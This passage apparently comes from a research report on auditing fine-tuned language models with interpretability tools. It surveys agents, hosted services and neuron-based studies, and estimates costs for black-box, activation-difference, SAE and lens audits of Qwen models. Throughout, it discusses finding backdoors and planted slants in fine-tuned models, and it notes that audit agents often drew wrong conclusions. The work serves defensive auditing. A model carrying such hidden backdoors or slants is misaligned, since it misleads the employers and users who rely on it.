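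Small developers may be auditing their fine-tuned models in private. A small company has little reason to publish an audit that found no problems, and good reason to withhold one that found a slant against employers. Download counts wouldn't show whether these audits happen, because a student's exercise and a company's audit would be counted the same way. Better evidence would be model documentation that named the tool, the layer, the controls and the result.

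### Hosted tools, courses and agents

The practical obstacles to interpretability research have become much smaller. Lin and colleagues write that getting started often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". One project they describe, InterpKit, lets users run common operations on a Hugging Face model with single commands. One command builds a steering direction from two contrasting words, applies it, and shows the ordinary and steered answers together.

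Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the subject through a course called ARENA, built software that lets a coding agent such as Claude Code repeat a published experiment on a different model. The user names the paper and the model in a sentence, and small models can run on a laptop. Goldfine used it to try reproducing an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on six open models with one to nine billion parameters. He called the result a draft and asked for comments, which is sensible because the agent that writes the code may also misread the paper.

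Commercial services offer to do more of the work. Goodfire sells Silico, which the company's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as an agent that plans and runs experiments and learns over time. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives the price as $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can cost more than a million dollars. These descriptions of Silico come from Goodfire or from an interview with one of its executives. A buyer could reasonably ask how often Silico has found planted behaviours and how often it has raised a false alarm on a harmless model.

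Agents can already do much of the engineering in an audit, such as loading the model, recording activations and ranking latents. It is less clear that they can interpret the results, since the AuditBench agents often drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

Two studies from November 2026 are more favourable to agents, and both use a model's own neurons instead of a trained dictionary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire researchers had agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested, among other things, whether a reader could use a description to predict when the neuron would be active or to write text that activated it. They conclude that neurons are easier to describe and predict than researchers had thought.

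Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested a more practical use. A Claude agent, or a simple search, chose neurons by the passages that activated them, their descriptions and the words they made more likely. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model also helped an auditor find planted behaviours, including backdoors. However, specialists ran these tests on models in which they knew what was hidden.

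### A budget for the nine-billion-parameter model

The figures below are estimates for the personnel-software company's LoRA fine-tune of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The assumptions are an A100 at $2 an hour, staff at $75 an hour, and an engineer who can write Python but has never worked on interpretability.

For a black-box audit, an agent would question the model in 16 separate runs, as in AuditBench. The agent's output would cost about $4, and having it read the model's answers perhaps $16 more. Four hours of GPU time would add $8. Setup might take four hours. Each run ends with ten predictions, so someone would then have to read 160, many of them duplicates. At two minutes each, that would take a little over five hours.

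The before-and-after comparison would use ADL, which averages differences in activations, and a language model that compares the two models' answers. The language model would cost about $13, the agent that reads the ADL results perhaps $5, and the GPU $8. Because the company used LoRA, the engineer may need to load only one model. If the company has kept the small matrices separate, the engineer can get the base model's activations by leaving out the term θ_B θ_A x. The estimate allows three hours for reading the results and a day for adapting Minder and colleagues' code, since they tested ADL on older models.

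With the released SAE, the computation takes minutes. The GPU would still cost about $8 because the engineer would keep it running while writing and correcting the scripts. The estimate includes eight hours for the scripts, three for the controls and six for checking 20 labels.

Training a new SAE with 65,536 latents for one middle layer, using 8 billion tokens, would take about 174 A100-hours and cost about $350. Running the language model would account for 128 of those hours. Labelling every latent would add about $330. An engineer who had never trained an SAE might need two weeks to get a good one, and then the same nine hours for controls and labels.

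| Option | Compute and model fees | Staff time | Total with wages | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box agent audit | $30 | 9 hours | $700 | A behaviour with a trigger that neither the agent nor the model writes |
| Before-and-after comparison | $25 | 11 hours | $850 | A slant that leaves only a faint trace, or which side the model takes |
| Released SAE | $10 | 17 hours | $1,300 | A concept for which the SAE has no latent |
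| New SAE for one layer | $700 | 89 hours | $7,400 | A rare concept, or one that is clear only at another layer |

Each option produces suspicions that the company still has to test. Testing three suspicions would add about nine hours, or $675. Wages make up at least nine-tenths of the total in every row, so cheaper GPUs would hardly change the comparison. A better agent might change it, if it reduced the hours without adding mistakes that someone had to find.

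The staff figures are the least certain. An experienced interpretability engineer could probably finish the released-SAE option in a day, while a beginner who misnumbered the layers without noticing could spend a week interpreting meaningless results. This company has little apparent reason to pay for a new SAE when training the released one further costs so little.

A text explainer would cost more than the released SAE, because the company would have to train its own. Training would take about 190 H100-hours, or $580 at $3 an hour, if the training time for Gemma 3 27B scales down in proportion to model size. The warm start would probably cost more, since generating the 500,000 descriptions in Bazzani and Mossing's recipe would cost $1,250 at about 250 tokens each and $10 per million tokens. The total would be about $1,800, not counting failed runs.

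If the company had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B instead, it could download an NLA. Describing ten tokens from each of its 400 test prompts would then take about half an hour on one GPU, assuming the NLA generates 1,000 tokens a second. Reading the 4,000 descriptions at half a minute each would take 33 hours, so the company would have to use a language model to sort them first or look at fewer tokens.

### A model with no released suite

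If the company had chosen Qwen3.6-27B, for which Neuronpedia lists no SAE release, the first two options would hardly change. The staff would do the same work, though the estimated GPU hours would triple because the model is three times as large.

The company could start with the improved Jacobian Lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey call the J++ lens, instead of the released SAE. The original lens averages its estimates over many token positions, including some very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group, and learns a weight for each estimate, which mostly means ignoring the bad groups. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original lens without other changes.

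The hosted demonstration runs the original Qwen3.6-27B, so the engineer would have to apply the lens to the fine-tuned copy locally and check that it still produces sensible words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

The other substitute is Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so an engineer can compare how active the neuron is in the base and fine-tuned models and check whether its vector has changed. They found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions, which suggests that descriptions written for the base model could remain useful. An agent could describe the 100 neurons that changed most for less than a dollar. The estimate allows three days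 of staff time because these methods are new and have fewer worked examples.

| Option for Qwen3.6-27B | Compute and model fees | Staff time | Total with wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box agent audit | $45 | 9 hours | $700 |
| Before-and-after comparison | $40 | 11 hours | $850 |
| J++ lens and neuron comparison | $25 | 24 hours | $1,800 |
| New SAE for one layer | $1,300 | 89 hours | $8,000 |

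The lens could miss anything that no single token expresses, and the neuron comparison could miss a change spread thinly over thousands of neurons. The figure for the new SAE assumes 81,920 latents and activations of 5,120 numbers, as in Qwen-Scope's SAEs for the previous 27-billion-parameter model. This is the only case in the budget where training an SAE from scratch might make sense, because no released SAE exists to adapt. The company would still spend about $8,000 on a single layer, and it would have no public labels to compare with its own.
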